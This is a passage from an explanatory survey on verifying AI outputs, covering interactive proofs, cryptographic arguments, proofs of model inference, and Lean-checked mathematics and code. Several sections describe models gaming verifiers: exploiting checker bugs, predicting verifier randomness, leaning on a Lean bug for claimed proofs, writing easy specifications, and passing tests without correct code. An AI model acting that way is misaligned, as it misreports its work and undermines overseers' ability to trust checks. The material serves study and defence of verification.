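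Errors in the data can also be random. *Interactive Proofs with Noisy Data*, by Amit, Rothblum and Goldwasser (2026), studies proofs of proximity and PAC verification when the prover and the verifier each see their own noisy copy of the data. The noise is persistent, so rereading an item gives the same wrong value. According to Couteau and colleagues, such proofs of proximity exist for every property in NC, the class of problems that many parallel processors can solve very quickly, if the honest prover sees clean data and the noise rate is known. Without these conditions, some properties in NC have no such proof, under a standard cryptographic assumption. Couteau and colleagues' own protocol allows the disagreements to follow any pattern but covers only averages.

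### Which scores can the auditor check?

The method works for any score computed from the frequencies of a few yes-or-no events. This includes an average of ratings between 0 and 1, because each rating can be turned into a yes-or-no event by checking whether it reaches a uniformly random threshold in that range. A rating of 0.6 does so with probability 60%.

| Claim about the model | Frequencies to certify |
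|---|---|
| Accuracy, or the rate of harmful or useful outputs | 1 |
| Average rating on a fixed scale | 1 |
| How often a random small change to the input changes the prediction | 1 |
| Calibration at one value, for example that events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time | 2 |
| Statistical parity: two groups receive positive predictions equally often | 4 |
| Equal opportunity: the same, among people whose true outcome is positive | 4 |
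| Equalized odds: the same, for each true outcome separately | 8 |

Checking a model's score on a small group takes more data. Suppose the auditor wants to check accuracy, with a gap of 2 points, for a group that makes up 5% of patients. Measured over all patients, that gap is only 0.1 points, for which $1/g^2$ is a million. The auditor needs fewer questions if they draw 50,000, keep the 2,500 or so from the group, and audit only those.

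All these guarantees require the model to stay fixed once the auditor has drawn the data. Otherwise, a company could train its model on the audit questions and make it far more accurate on them than on others. An updated model needs a new audit. Couteau and colleagues leave open how to combine their protocols with methods that prevent such changes, including cryptographic proofs that a company ran a particular model.

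### Two competing provers

With a second prover, the auditor may need to check only one answer. In refereed learning, Canetti and colleagues' method for choosing the better of two models, two provers compete and the auditor runs a single experiment to decide which one to believe. How much work the provers must do depends on how close the chosen model must come to the better one.

To choose a model whose error rate is at most $\eta$ above the better model's, the provers test about $1/\eta^2$ inputs, or 10,000 for $\eta = 1\%$. They need far fewer experiments if the researcher also allows a relative error $\varepsilon$, so that the chosen model's error rate is at most $(1+\varepsilon)$ times the better model's, plus $\eta$. She then draws about

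$$\Big(1 + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\Big)\frac{1}{\eta}$$

unlabelled inputs, and the provers run both models on all of them. Inputs on which the models make the same prediction can't favour either one, so the provers determine the true answer for only about $1 + 1/\varepsilon^2$ of the others. For $\eta = 1\%$ and $\varepsilon = 10\%$, that is 10,100 inputs but only 101 experiments, ignoring constants.

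Without the additive error $\eta$, the problem is much harder. If one model errs on one input in a million and the other on two, a random sample will rarely contain an input on which they differ. Canetti and colleagues therefore have the provers help the researcher randomly sample the inputs on which the models disagree, without letting a dishonest prover bias the sample. For right-or-wrong predictions on uniformly random inputs, the chosen model's error rate is within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the better one's. For other input distributions and other distance-based losses, the factor is $3+\varepsilon$. The researcher still makes only one query, whereas with a single prover she would need the true answer for almost every possible input. But the honest prover may need time exponential in the input length. Canetti and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, this is unavoidable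 in general because such a protocol could solve 3SAT, a logic problem believed to have no fast algorithm.

The same method could settle a dispute about the chatbot's score, with a competitor as the second prover, but only if rechecking a grade gives a definite answer. Suppose the honest prover's doctor and the auditor's doctor disagree on 0.5% of answers, and a dishonest prover knows which ones. To shift the score by 2 points, the dishonest prover has to dispute 2% of the grades, and it can include all of that 0.5%. If the auditor rechecks one disputed answer at random, she sides with the dishonest prover 25% of the time.

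### Are a model's probabilities consistent?

To check calibration, an auditor has to compare a model's probabilities with what happened, but she can check whether the probabilities are consistent with each other without knowing any outcomes. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a model that predicts each party has a 60% chance of winning the same election. Anyone who bought a bet on each party at those prices would pay $1.20 for at most $1 in winnings.

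Inconsistencies between conditional probabilities can be harder to notice. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance of rain on cloudy days and 10% on clear days. It also gives an 80% chance that a rainy day is cloudy and a 50% chance that a dry day is. If a single joint distribution fits all these answers, then

$$p(\text{rain}\mid\text{cloudy})\,p(\text{cloudy}\mid\text{dry})\,p(\text{dry}\mid\text{clear})\,p(\text{clear}\mid\text{rain})$$

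must equal

$$p(\text{cloudy}\mid\text{rain})\,p(\text{rain}\mid\text{clear})\,p(\text{clear}\mid\text{dry})\,p(\text{dry}\mid\text{cloudy}) .$$

If a joint distribution fits, multiplying either product by the overall probabilities of rain, dry, cloudy and clear gives the product of the probabilities of the four weather combinations. The two products must then be equal, but the first is 0.045 and the second is 0.02, so no joint distribution fits.

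*On the Complexity of the Compatibility Problem for Succinctly Encoded Conditional Distributions* (2026) proves that, for two variables with no zero probabilities, any inconsistency can be exposed in this way by some set of four values. A critic can therefore prove an inconsistency by naming those four values. Proving consistency is harder because, with 100-bit variables, there are $2^{400}$ sets to rule out.

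*How to Verify Probabilistic Consistency of Predictive Models*, by Paradise, Richardson, Bengio and Goldwasser (2026), gives a proof system for this harder claim. According to Couteau and colleagues, it lets a polynomial-time verifier check that a model's conditional probabilities approximately fit some joint distribution. The system is an *interactive PCP*, in which the prover first fixes a long written proof and then answers the verifier's questions. The verifier reads only a few places in the proof. It needs a description of the model as a circuit but no data about the world, so a model can pass if its probabilities are consistent with each other but inaccurate.

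## Must a proof withstand every prover, or only efficient ones?

Most of the proofs described so far are *information-theoretically sound*, meaning their guarantees hold against every prover, however much it can compute. If Bob's model outputs a wrong GCD, the Bézout verifier will reject any proof the model offers, however intelligent it is. Bob therefore doesn't need to know how the developers trained the model, what its goals are or how capable it is.

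An *argument* has only *computational soundness*, which means that convincing proofs of false claims exist, but finding one would require the prover to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. The *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, traces arguments to work by Gilles Brassard and colleagues in 1986. If the prover is a trained model, relying on an argument means assuming that the model can't solve that problem.

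The problem is often to find a collision in a *hash function*, which turns an input of any length into a short string of, say, 256 bits. A collision is a pair of different inputs with the same hash. Collisions must exist because there are more inputs than outputs, but the function is *collision-resistant* if no feasible computation finds one.

### Committing to a long proof

A company that wants to prove that a logical formula with a billion variables is satisfiable could send a list of satisfying values, which takes 125 megabytes. An argument, which only has to be sound against efficient provers, can take a few hundred kilobytes. Complexity theorists have strong evidence that proofs that are sound against every prover can't be this short for all such formulas.

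Joe Kilian showed how to build such an argument in 1992. He started from a *probabilistically checkable proof* (PCP), a long and redundant version of an ordinary proof that a verifier can check by reading a few random entries. If the claim is false, every possible string fails this check with substantial probability. The PCP is too long to send, so the prover keeps it and commits to it with a *hash tree*:

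1. The verifier picks a hash function and sends it to the prover.
2. The prover writes the PCP and hashes every entry. It hashes these results in pairs, then hashes the new results in pairs, until a single hash remains. It sends this hash, called the *root*.
3. The verifier chooses a few entries at random and asks for them.
4. The prover sends the entries, each with the other hashes needed to recompute the root. The verifier accepts if every recomputed root matches the one from step 2 and the entries pass the PCP's check.

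In a tree with eight entries, opening entry 3 takes three hashes: one for entry 4, one for entries 1 and 2 together, and one for entries 5 to 8. With a trillion entries, it takes 40 hashes. If each check reads three entries and exposes a false claim half the time, 40 checks reduce the soundness error to about one in a trillion, and the hashes for all 120 entries take up about 150 kilobytes.

The prover must send the root before it learns which entries the verifier will read, because otherwise it could make up entries that pass. To change an entry afterwards and keep the same root, it would need a collision, two different inputs with the same hash, somewhere on the path from that entry to the root. A prover with unlimited computing power could find such collisions and answer every question as it liked.

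Kilian's protocol takes four messages, however long the computation is. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives both information-theoretic protocols and arguments for computations that consult an outside source. The information-theoretic protocols need more rounds as the computation's longest chain of dependent steps grows, but one of the arguments needs only a constant number.

### Removing the conversation

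After choosing the hash function, Kilian's verifier sends only random choices. In *Computationally Sound Proofs*, Silvio Micali replaced these with a hash of the root. The prover computes this hash, uses it to determine which entries to open, and publishes the proof as one string that anyone can check. If the prover changes an entry after seeing which ones it must open, the root changes, and so does the selection. Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir had introduced this technique in 1986. A prover can apply it to any public-coin protocol by hashing the whole transcript so far to get each challenge.

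Without a live verifier, the prover can secretly try one root after another until it gets questions it can answer. A soundness error of one in a trillion is then too large, because a prover can make a trillion attempts. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a design for proving how a language model produced its answers, allows for $2^{64}$ attempts. If a provider cheats on half of the computation, each random sample has an even chance of exposing it. With 105 samples, a single attempt succeeds with probability $2^{-105}$, and the probability that any of $2^{64}$ attempts succeeds is at most $2^{-41}$.

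The standard security proof for this technique treats the hash function as a random table, but a real hash function is a short program that the prover can run and analyse. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025), in *How to Prove False Statements*, showed that this difference can make a widely studied proof system unsound. Earlier failures of this kind involved protocols that researchers had designed to fail. For every choice of hash function, the 2025 paper shows how to construct a computation for which the non-interactive system accepts a false statement. It also shows how to rewrite any computation, without changing what it computes, so that the system accepts whatever output the person rewriting it wants.

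Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* calls the result exciting in theory but still contrived, and predicts no practical attacks from it. A provider that must prove the output of a fixed, published program probably has less opportunity to exploit this weakness than one that writes the program itself. The attack doesn't affect the interactive version, in which the verifier generates its own randomness.

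### Arguments about distributions

Hash trees also help with claims about unknown distributions. Chiesa and Gur's general proof includes a description of the whole distribution, which takes several terabytes for $10^{12}$ items. In *How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property*, Herman and Rothblum (2025) have the prover commit to the description with a hash tree instead of sending it all. Each node of the tree also contains a probability. A parent's probability must equal the sum of its two children's, and the root's must be 1.

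Suppose four items have probabilities 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. The two nodes above them each contain 0.5. To open the third item, the prover sends 0.3, the 0.2 next to it and the 0.5 for the first two items, along with the hashes. The verifier checks the sums as well as the hashes, because otherwise the prover could commit to a probability of 0.5 for every item.

The verifier can also draw items from the committed distribution. It picks a random number between 0 and 1, say 0.62, and asks for the item at which the running total reaches that number. In this case, that is the third item, which covers 0.5 to 0.8. The verifier can now run an identity test against its own samples. If the test accepts, the committed description is close to the real distribution. The prover can then use another argument to show that the description has the claimed property, and the verifier again reads only a few places.

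Herman and Rothblum's protocol works for any property for which a polynomial-time algorithm, given a full description of a distribution, can estimate how far the distribution is from having the property. One such property is that adding a feature to a record never makes the record less common. The best known test for this property without a prover takes on the order of $N/\log N$ samples. In the protocol, the verifier needs about $\sqrt{N}/\varepsilon^2$ samples, and the two parties exchange four messages. The only assumption is that collision-resistant hash functions exist. The honest prover needs roughly $N$ samples and polynomial time.

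For $10^{12}$ items, a million openings with 40 hashes each take about 1.3 gigabytes. At $\varepsilon = 10\%$, the factor $1/\varepsilon^2$ raises this to about 130 gigabytes, but that is still far less than the full description. The weaker soundness doesn't reduce the number of samples, because the lower bound of $\sqrt{N}/\varepsilon^2$ also holds for arguments.

Herman and Rothblum also apply their protocol to machine learning. If an analyst claims to have found the hypothesis with nearly the fewest errors on $N$ labelled examples, a verifier can check the claim by drawing about $\sqrt{N}/\varepsilon^2$ of them. But the verifier has to send its own samples to the prover, so the protocol isn't public-coin. Micali's method therefore doesn't apply, and the analyst can't publish one proof for everybody. Herman and Rothblum leave open whether a public-coin version exists.

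### Did this model produce this answer?

Bob may also want to know whether his answer came from the model he paid for, since a provider could save money by secretly using a smaller one. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system that lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes another system and states what such a proof establishes:

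$$y = F(W, x, r),$$

where $F$ is a published program, $W$ the committed weights, $x$ the prompt, $r$ a random seed that the provider didn't choose, and $y$ the output. If the model's answer of 42 is wrong, the provider can prove this equation just as easily as if it were right. Canetti and colleagues consider proofs of correct computation ill-suited to assessing a model's accuracy, even when the verifier has the model's code. *FlashProve-Next* also explicitly excludes the truth of anything the model gets from outside tools.

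These proofs have become much cheaper. *DiFR* (2025) quotes an estimate that an earlier system, zkLLM, would need 18 days to prove 2,000 generated tokens. That estimate assumes a separate proof for every token. Once the text is finished, a prover can check all the tokens in a single pass, as Sable does. The times below are for a single graphics processor, but the processors differ:

| System | Model | Tokens processed | Proving time |
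|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 2,048 | 803 s |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters, 16 billion used per token | 24 × 1,024 | 223 s |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 4,096 | 92.5 s |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 16,384 | 397.5 s |

By default, each FlashProve proof checks only the one token after its 1,024-token window, while Sable's proofs cover the whole reply. But FlashProve, unlike Sable, keeps the weights secret. Sable's 4,096-token proof costs 6.4 cents, is 135 megabytes in size, and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same model in Solberg's own software, and about 90 times as long as in faster commercial-style software. Song puts FlashProve's overhead at 71 to 93 times the time needed to process the prompt.

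Both systems prove a version of the model that uses only integers, because results in ordinary floating-point arithmetic can depend on details such as the order of additions. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 agreed with the original on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions in a test text. The provider must therefore serve the integer version, or the proof will be about a different computation.

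*FlashProve-Next* instead checks random samples of the original floating-point computation. Under its default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, without violating the claim. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes an even lighter check, in which the provider commits to all the intermediate values with a hash tree and opens only those on a few random paths. For a model with 7 billion parameters, committing took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds to produce a full proof with zkLLM. A single check may miss cheating, so the method is better suited to repeated audits.

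Proofs of inference could help with audits of test scores, because these audits require the model to stay fixed. At Sable's price, proving that 2,500 answers came from the committed weights would cost about $160 if each prompt and its answer totaled 4,096 tokens.

A proof of *training* would show that the committed weights came from a stated procedure and dataset, but not that the model is good. It also takes much more computation. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), committing to the weights of a model with 13 billion parameters took about half an hour, and the proof then took 131 seconds for 512 tokens. At that rate, proving a training run on a trillion tokens would take one machine about 8,000 years, so for large models such proofs are practical only as spot checks.

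### Training against the verifier

In FlashProve and Sable, a separate program writes the proofs, so the model doesn't have to learn anything about them. A self-proving model learns to write proofs itself, and reinforcement learning from verifier feedback rewards whatever the verifier's code accepts. The soundness theorem applies to the protocol, which the code may not follow exactly.

Suppose a programmer writes the Bézout verifier with 16-bit integers, which keep only the remainder after division by 65,536. The model claims that the GCD of 212 and 159 is 1 and sends the coefficients $(0, 7007)$. The correct value of $7007 \times 159$ is 1,114,113, but the verifier computes 1 and accepts. The theorem still gives $s = 0$, yet a prover can make this verifier accept the answer 1 for every pair in which at least one number is odd. Sable does its arithmetic modulo a 31-bit prime, so Solberg had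 to prove limits on every intermediate value to rule out such errors.

*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), which describes a 560-billion-parameter model that writes formal mathematical proofs, adds a "legality detection" step to make accepted proofs more reliable.

A sound protocol can also fail if the prover can predict the verifier's coin tosses. If the verifier in the graph protocol computes its tosses from the two input graphs, perhaps to make tests reproducible, a model can learn the rule in training and pass every round even when the graphs are isomorphic. The same can happen if training reuses a small set of challenges.

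Even well-designed software randomness weakens an information-theoretic guarantee. Computers usually stretch a short random seed into a long string of bits. Twenty rounds of the graph protocol with 20-point graphs use about 1,240 random bits. If these come from a 256-bit seed and the graphs have no symmetries, almost certainly only one seed could have produced the shuffled graphs that the verifier sends. A prover with unlimited computing power could find that seed and work out every coin toss. The protocol is therefore an argument unless the verifier gets all its bits from a physical source.

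A common mistake in non-interactive proofs is to hash only part of the transcript. *SoK* (2024), a survey of security flaws in such systems, explains that a prover may then be able to choose some of its messages after it knows the challenge. Computer-checked proofs of soundness don't necessarily rule this mistake out. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) covers only the interactive protocol, although the running program uses hashing. According to Solberg, FlashProve's protocol has a computer-checked proof, but its developers have only tested the code that runs it.

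If there is a 1% chance that the code contains an exploitable flaw, reducing $s$ from $2^{-40}$ to $2^{-100}$ barely changes the overall risk. Reviewing the code and protecting the source of randomness would reduce it much more.

### Is it safe to rely on a model's limits?

Chen and colleagues describe AI models as powerful but computationally bounded, which is the main reason to think arguments are enough. Brute force is no threat, because finding a collision in a good 256-bit hash function by trial takes about $2^{128}$ evaluations. A billion machines, each computing ten billion hashes per second, would need about a trillion years. Ordinary training wouldn't find a collision either, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce behavior that has already occurred.

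The danger is that a model finds a mathematical weakness in the hash function. Researchers found collisions in two widely used functions, MD5 in 2004 and SHA-1 in 2017, with far less work than brute force. The main evidence that today's functions are secure is that experts have tried to break them for years and failed. That evidence is weaker when the prover is a model that may be better at mathematics than those experts. Aaronson reports that AI has already settled one problem that people had worked on for decades, the exponent of matrix multiplication. The *State of the Art Report* raises the related concern that a prover able to break the assumptions might still be efficient enough to produce false proofs in practice.

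It therefore seems sensible to use an information-theoretically sound verifier when one needs little computation, as for GCDs, because nobody then has to estimate how good the model is at cryptanalysis. For a long computation there may be no such verifier, but an argument still gives far better evidence than the provider's unsupported claim.

How an argument is used also affects how strong its assumptions must be. Someone who breaks the hash function next year could forge non-interactive proofs from then on, but couldn't undermine an interactive exchange that ended today. Kilian's verifier also picks its hash function at random from a large family. If it picks only after the model's training ends, a collision the model learned for one function is unlikely to help it with another.

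## Which practical tasks have a sound verifier?

In principle, Adi Shamir's 1992 theorem IP = PSPACE provides a sound verifier for every yes-or-no question that a computer can answer with polynomial memory (the class PSPACE), however long it takes. One such question is whether a given player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. Amit and colleagues cite the theorem to show how widely their theory applies, since any of these questions could be a self-proving model's task.

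But the honest prover in Shamir's theorem may need an astronomical amount of time. The reason is easiest to see in the protocol the theorem rests on.

### The sum-check protocol

Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised the sum-check protocol shortly before Shamir's result. With it, a prover can convince a verifier of the sum of a polynomial over all inputs of zeros and ones. Take

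$$g(x_1,x_2) = x_1 + 2x_1x_2 ,$$

with all arithmetic modulo 101. Its values at (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) are 0, 0, 1 and 3, so the sum is 4. The proof goes as follows:

1. The prover claims that the sum is 4 and sends the polynomial $4X$, which should equal $g(X,0) + g(X,1)$. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to 4.
2. The verifier replies with a random number, say 5. The value of $4X$ there is 20, so the prover must now show that $g(5,0) + g(5,1) = 20$.
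3. The prover sends $5 + 10Y$, which should equal $g(5,Y)$. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 5 and 15, add up to 20.
4. The verifier draws another random number, say 7. The value of $5 + 10Y$ there is 75. The verifier computes $g(5,7) = 5 + 2 \cdot 5 \cdot 7 = 75$ itself and accepts.

If the prover claims that the sum is 5, it can't send $4X$, because the values of $4X$ at 0 and 1 add up to 4. It has to send something else, such as $5X$. The verifier rejects any message that isn't a straight line, and two different lines agree at one point at most, which here is $X = 0$. If the verifier draws any other number, the prover has to defend a new false claim. With 5, for example, it must show that $g(5,0) + g(5,1)$ is 25, when it is 20. The same argument applies in the second round. The chance of drawing a point where the lines agree is at most 1/101 in each round, so the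 soundness error is at most 2/101, or about 2%. With a prime near $2^{61}$ instead of 101, it is less than one in $10^{18}$.

The verifier could just as easily add up the four values itself when there are two variables, but 50 variables give about $10^{15}$ values. The verifier still needs only 50 short messages and one evaluation of $g$ to check that larger sum.

We can turn a logical formula into a polynomial by writing "$a$ and $b$" as $ab$ and "not $a$" as $1-a$. The polynomial is 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false, so its sum over all assignments is the number that satisfy the formula. To prove that a formula is unsatisfiable, the prover shows that this sum is 0, modulo a prime larger than the number of assignments. Shamir extended the method to formulas with alternating "for all" and "there exists", which can express every problem in PSPACE. The verifier's work stays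 small, but the honest prover must add up exponentially many values.

### Proofs with an efficient prover

Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum's system, first published in 2008, avoids the exponential work for computations that a *shallow circuit* can do. A circuit arranges additions and multiplications in layers, and each layer uses only results from the layer below. Each value in a layer equals a sum over the values in the layer below, so the sum-check protocol can turn a claim about one layer into a claim about the layer below. The final claim is about the input, and the verifier can check it without help.

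The honest prover needs only polynomial time. If the circuit's wiring follows a regular pattern, the verifier's time grows with the length of the input and the number of layers, but only slightly with the number of operations. For example, multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices by the textbook method takes a billion multiplications but only 11 layers, one for the multiplications and ten for adding the results in pairs. The input has two million numbers, so the verifier does far less work than the prover.

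The saving disappears if each step needs the result of the previous one, because a million such steps take a million layers. In 2016, Omer Reingold, Guy Rothblum and Ron Rothblum constructed doubly efficient proofs for long sequential computations that use little memory.

Chen and colleagues point out that the classical results assume a computation with an exact mathematical definition. These results help someone who knows how to compute an answer but lacks the computing power to do it. People mostly use learned models for tasks that nobody knows how to program. Sometimes this is because correctness depends on human judgement. In mathematics and programming, however, a correct answer often has an exact definition but is hard to find.

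### Formal mathematics

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. A small program called the *kernel* accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier steps or from a few axioms. Amit and colleagues therefore count models that write Lean proofs as self-proving models for a particular proof system.

The input is a formal statement, the model sends a proof in a single message, and a proof assistant's kernel is the verifier. The kernel is deterministic, so the soundness error is 0 as long as the axioms are consistent and the kernel has no bugs. Gödel showed that some true statements have no proof, so completeness requires the ground truth to be whether a statement is provable, not whether it is true.

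A model's score on a theorem-proving benchmark equals its Verifiability on those problems, since both are the fraction of problems for which it submits a proof that the checker accepts. On Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), a set of 100 advanced undergraduate and graduate problems, four systems had reached 100% by 29 October 2026. One of them, Claude Sonnet 5.5, took about six minutes and cost about 56 cents per problem. A perfect score on 100 problems gives 95% confidence that a model's Verifiability on similar problems is at least 97%. DeepSeek V4 scored only 16% because it usually ran out of turns before submitting anything, but nearly every proof it did submit was valid.

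Research mathematics is harder, partly because many theorems are hard to state in Lean. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) examined 207 papers from that leading journal and stated the main results of 50 in Lean. For many of the others, Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, lacks the necessary definitions. By 2 October 2026, users had submitted accepted proofs for 40 of the 50. Lean's public leaderboard includes these problems, and its leading system had solved 264 leaderboard problems by late November. One was the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, which Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl had already proved on paper. Most problems there have a known proof, so they mainly test whether a model can formalise one.

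The largest such project is a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how a team of Claude agents completed it in a little under two weeks in August 2026. According to Anthropic, the proof contains 29,511 theorems in about 13 million lines of Lean. A reader needs to understand only one short statement to know what it proves, which is that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solution in positive integers when $n$ is greater than 2. A comparison program confirmed that this statement matches Mathlib's statement of the theorem.

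Models have also found new results that come with formal proofs. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse. Alpöge credited the model Claude Fable with work that led to it. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) checks the counterexample in Isabelle, a proof assistant with a different kernel from Lean's.

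A Claude model then settled the invariant subspace problem, the question of whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace other than zero and the whole space into itself. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) recounts how Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced a proof in 2013 that the answer was yes, and withdrew it after a gap was found within days. Per Enflo also argued in 2023 that the answer was yes. The model proved on 14 November 2026 that the answer is no, by constructing an operator with no such subspace. Anthropic published the five-page paper on 2 December with a Lean version that has no gaps and uses only the three standard axioms. Two external checkers accepted the Lean version's main theorems.

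### Bugs in the checker

Like the Bézout verifier with 16-bit integers, a proof checker can have bugs that make it unsound. Lean FRO's *The Lean Language Reference* (2026) describes a kernel bug, fixed on 28 July 2026, that let a malicious program get any statement accepted, even a false one. Lean's chief architect, Leonardo de Moura, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, reports that three days before the fix, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that relied on the bug.

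A second checker, nanoda, didn't have this bug, so running both would have stopped the simplest attack. But Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both this bug and a different bug in nanoda. Independent checkers make accidental errors much less likely to pass, but they give less protection against a prover that looks for bugs in all of them.

Trained models have already benefited from such bugs. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) describe a bug in an older version of Lean that let a command report success without producing a kernel-checked proof. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on it. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman expect reinforcement learning to find any loophole that increases the reward.

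Benchmarks also differ in which software they rely on. Vals AI accepts proofs that run compiled code, but these proofs are sound only if Lean's compiler is also correct. An earlier version of its grader rejected them, and the change affected seven models, each on one problem.

### Code with machine-checked specifications

Programmers can verify software in the same way. Someone writes a *specification*, which defines what the program must do on every allowed input, and the model writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification. Besides Lean, common tools are Dafny and Verus, which verifies Rust programs. With Dafny and Verus, the model adds hints to the program and an automatic solver fills in the rest of the proof, so the solver has to be correct too.

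Benchmarks of verified code differ in how much they give the model, as a comparison in *P³* (2026) shows. Some supply the specification and the program and require only the proof, some supply only the specification, and some supply neither. DafnyBench is one of the easiest, because the model only has to restore missing hints. The best score was about 68% in the original study and later rose to about 89%, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026). In June 2026 the agent in *AxDafny* (2026) verified 725 of the 782 programs, or 92.7%.

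Writing a correct program can be much easier than proving it correct. VeriContest, published in May 2026, has 946 programming-contest problems in Rust. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports the original results for GPT-5.5, which wrote correct programs for 92% of the problems but completed the proof for only 14%, even when given the specification and a correct program. This gap between correctness and Verifiability is larger than the one in the GCD experiment. Several stronger models have come out since.

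Verified code is also in practical use. According to Lean FRO, Microsoft uses Lean to verify cryptographic algorithms in SymCrypt, a library used in its products. De Moura (*Lean*, May 2026) presented a version of the compression program zlib that an AI had converted to Lean. The AI also proved that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than one gibibyte returns the original data, at every compression level.

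### The specification gap

The zlib theorem would also hold if "compress" and "decompress" both left the data unchanged, because the original would still come back. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the compressed file is smaller or that other programs can read it. The converted program did pass zlib's test suite, but passing tests is weaker evidence than a proof.

This is an instance of the *specification gap*. A checker certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. No checker can close the gap completely, because the intended meaning exists only in somebody's head or in ordinary language. No program checks that the Lean statement for the invariant subspace problem matches the paper, either. Matemáticas y sus fronteras mentions two known differences. The Lean version obtains the operator as a weaker kind of limit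 than the paper does, and one estimate has an extra factor of two. Both concern the construction, so they shouldn't matter to anyone who only wants to know whether such an operator exists.

Some errors come from conventions in Lean that differ from ordinary mathematics. For natural numbers, $2 - 3$ is 0 in Lean, and $2/0$ is also 0. Other errors leave a theorem with assumptions that can't all be true, so anything follows from them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found an example in a problem about the shortest period of a sequence. Its formal version assumed that no number smaller than the shortest period was a period, but the definition it used always counted 0 as a period. A model could then "prove" the theorem in a few steps without doing any of the intended mathematics.

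Even experts make such mistakes fairly often. Browning's team wrote their 50 statements by hand over ten months, and people experienced in Lean reviewed them. The team then asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to look for errors. The models found mistakes in 11 of the 50 formal statements (22%). With a sample this small, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 13% to 35%. In another seven cases, the published theorem itself lacked a necessary assumption. One such theorem bounded a positive number by a multiple of $\log \ell$, which fails for $\ell = 1$ because $\log 1 = 0$. Browning's team fixed all these errors before releasing the dataset, and by October nobody had found another.

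They also report that the maintainers of Formal Conjectures, a larger collection with 3,604 statements, had merged 511 corrections of this kind. That is about 14 for every 100 statements, although some statements may have needed more than one. Ammanamanchi's team used automatic tools to search about 10,000 problems from five benchmarks and their variants, and found 398 faults that a machine could confirm, such as statements with a counterexample. This count doesn't give an error rate, because the variants share many problems and the tools can't detect most differences in meaning.

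Faulty statements can lower or raise a benchmark score. No model can prove a false statement, so including one lowers the score. Scores rise when a statement is easier than the original, and *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found that models get full credit for proving these easier versions.

For a user, the gap works like a soundness error that improving the kernel cannot reduce. If a fraction $q$ of formal statements have the wrong meaning and a model proves a fraction $\beta$ of all statements, then up to $q/\beta$ of the accepted proofs are for statements with the wrong meaning. With Browning's pre-audit figure of $q = 22\%$ and $\beta = 80\%$, that is up to 28%. The true figure would probably be lower, because some faulty statements are false and have no proof.

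Letting the model write the specification is riskier still, since a model trained to get proofs accepted may learn to write specifications that are easy to meet. VeriContest checked its specifications through expert review and testing. Each specification had to allow examples of correct behaviour and reject altered examples. Such tests can reveal that a specification is too weak, but they can't show that it is right. Cases like Fermat's Last Theorem are the safest, because the statement is short and uses definitions that many people have already read.

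### Do verifiable rewards train self-proving models?

Developers now routinely train language models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers and training reinforces the accepted ones. Nathan Lambert and colleagues named the method in 2024. Amit and colleagues regard RLVR as an implementation of RLVF, with an added penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, and cite RLVR's success as evidence for their approach.

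The two updates are nearly the same, and if the reward comes from the Lean kernel, the claim is right. But in much of RLVR, the reward comes from a program that compares the model's final answer with an answer key and ignores the reasoning. If the key is correct, this check never accepts a wrong answer to a question in the key, but it can't check answers to other questions. When Bob asks a new algebra question, there is no stored answer, and training hasn't taught the model to give him evidence he could check. Training with an answer key therefore improves correctness, as it did for the GCD model that learned from answers only, but it doesn't produce a self-proving model.

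Some rewards are sound checks of only one property of a reply. For example, a program can check on any input whether a reply has exactly 100 words. That check is sound only for the word count, so a reply that passes can still be nonsense.

Test suites work on new programs, but they aren't sound. If a program fails on one input in 1,000, it still passes 100 random tests about 90% of the time. If it fails only on leap days and no test includes one, it passes every time. A model trained against the tests may also learn to pass them without writing a correct program.

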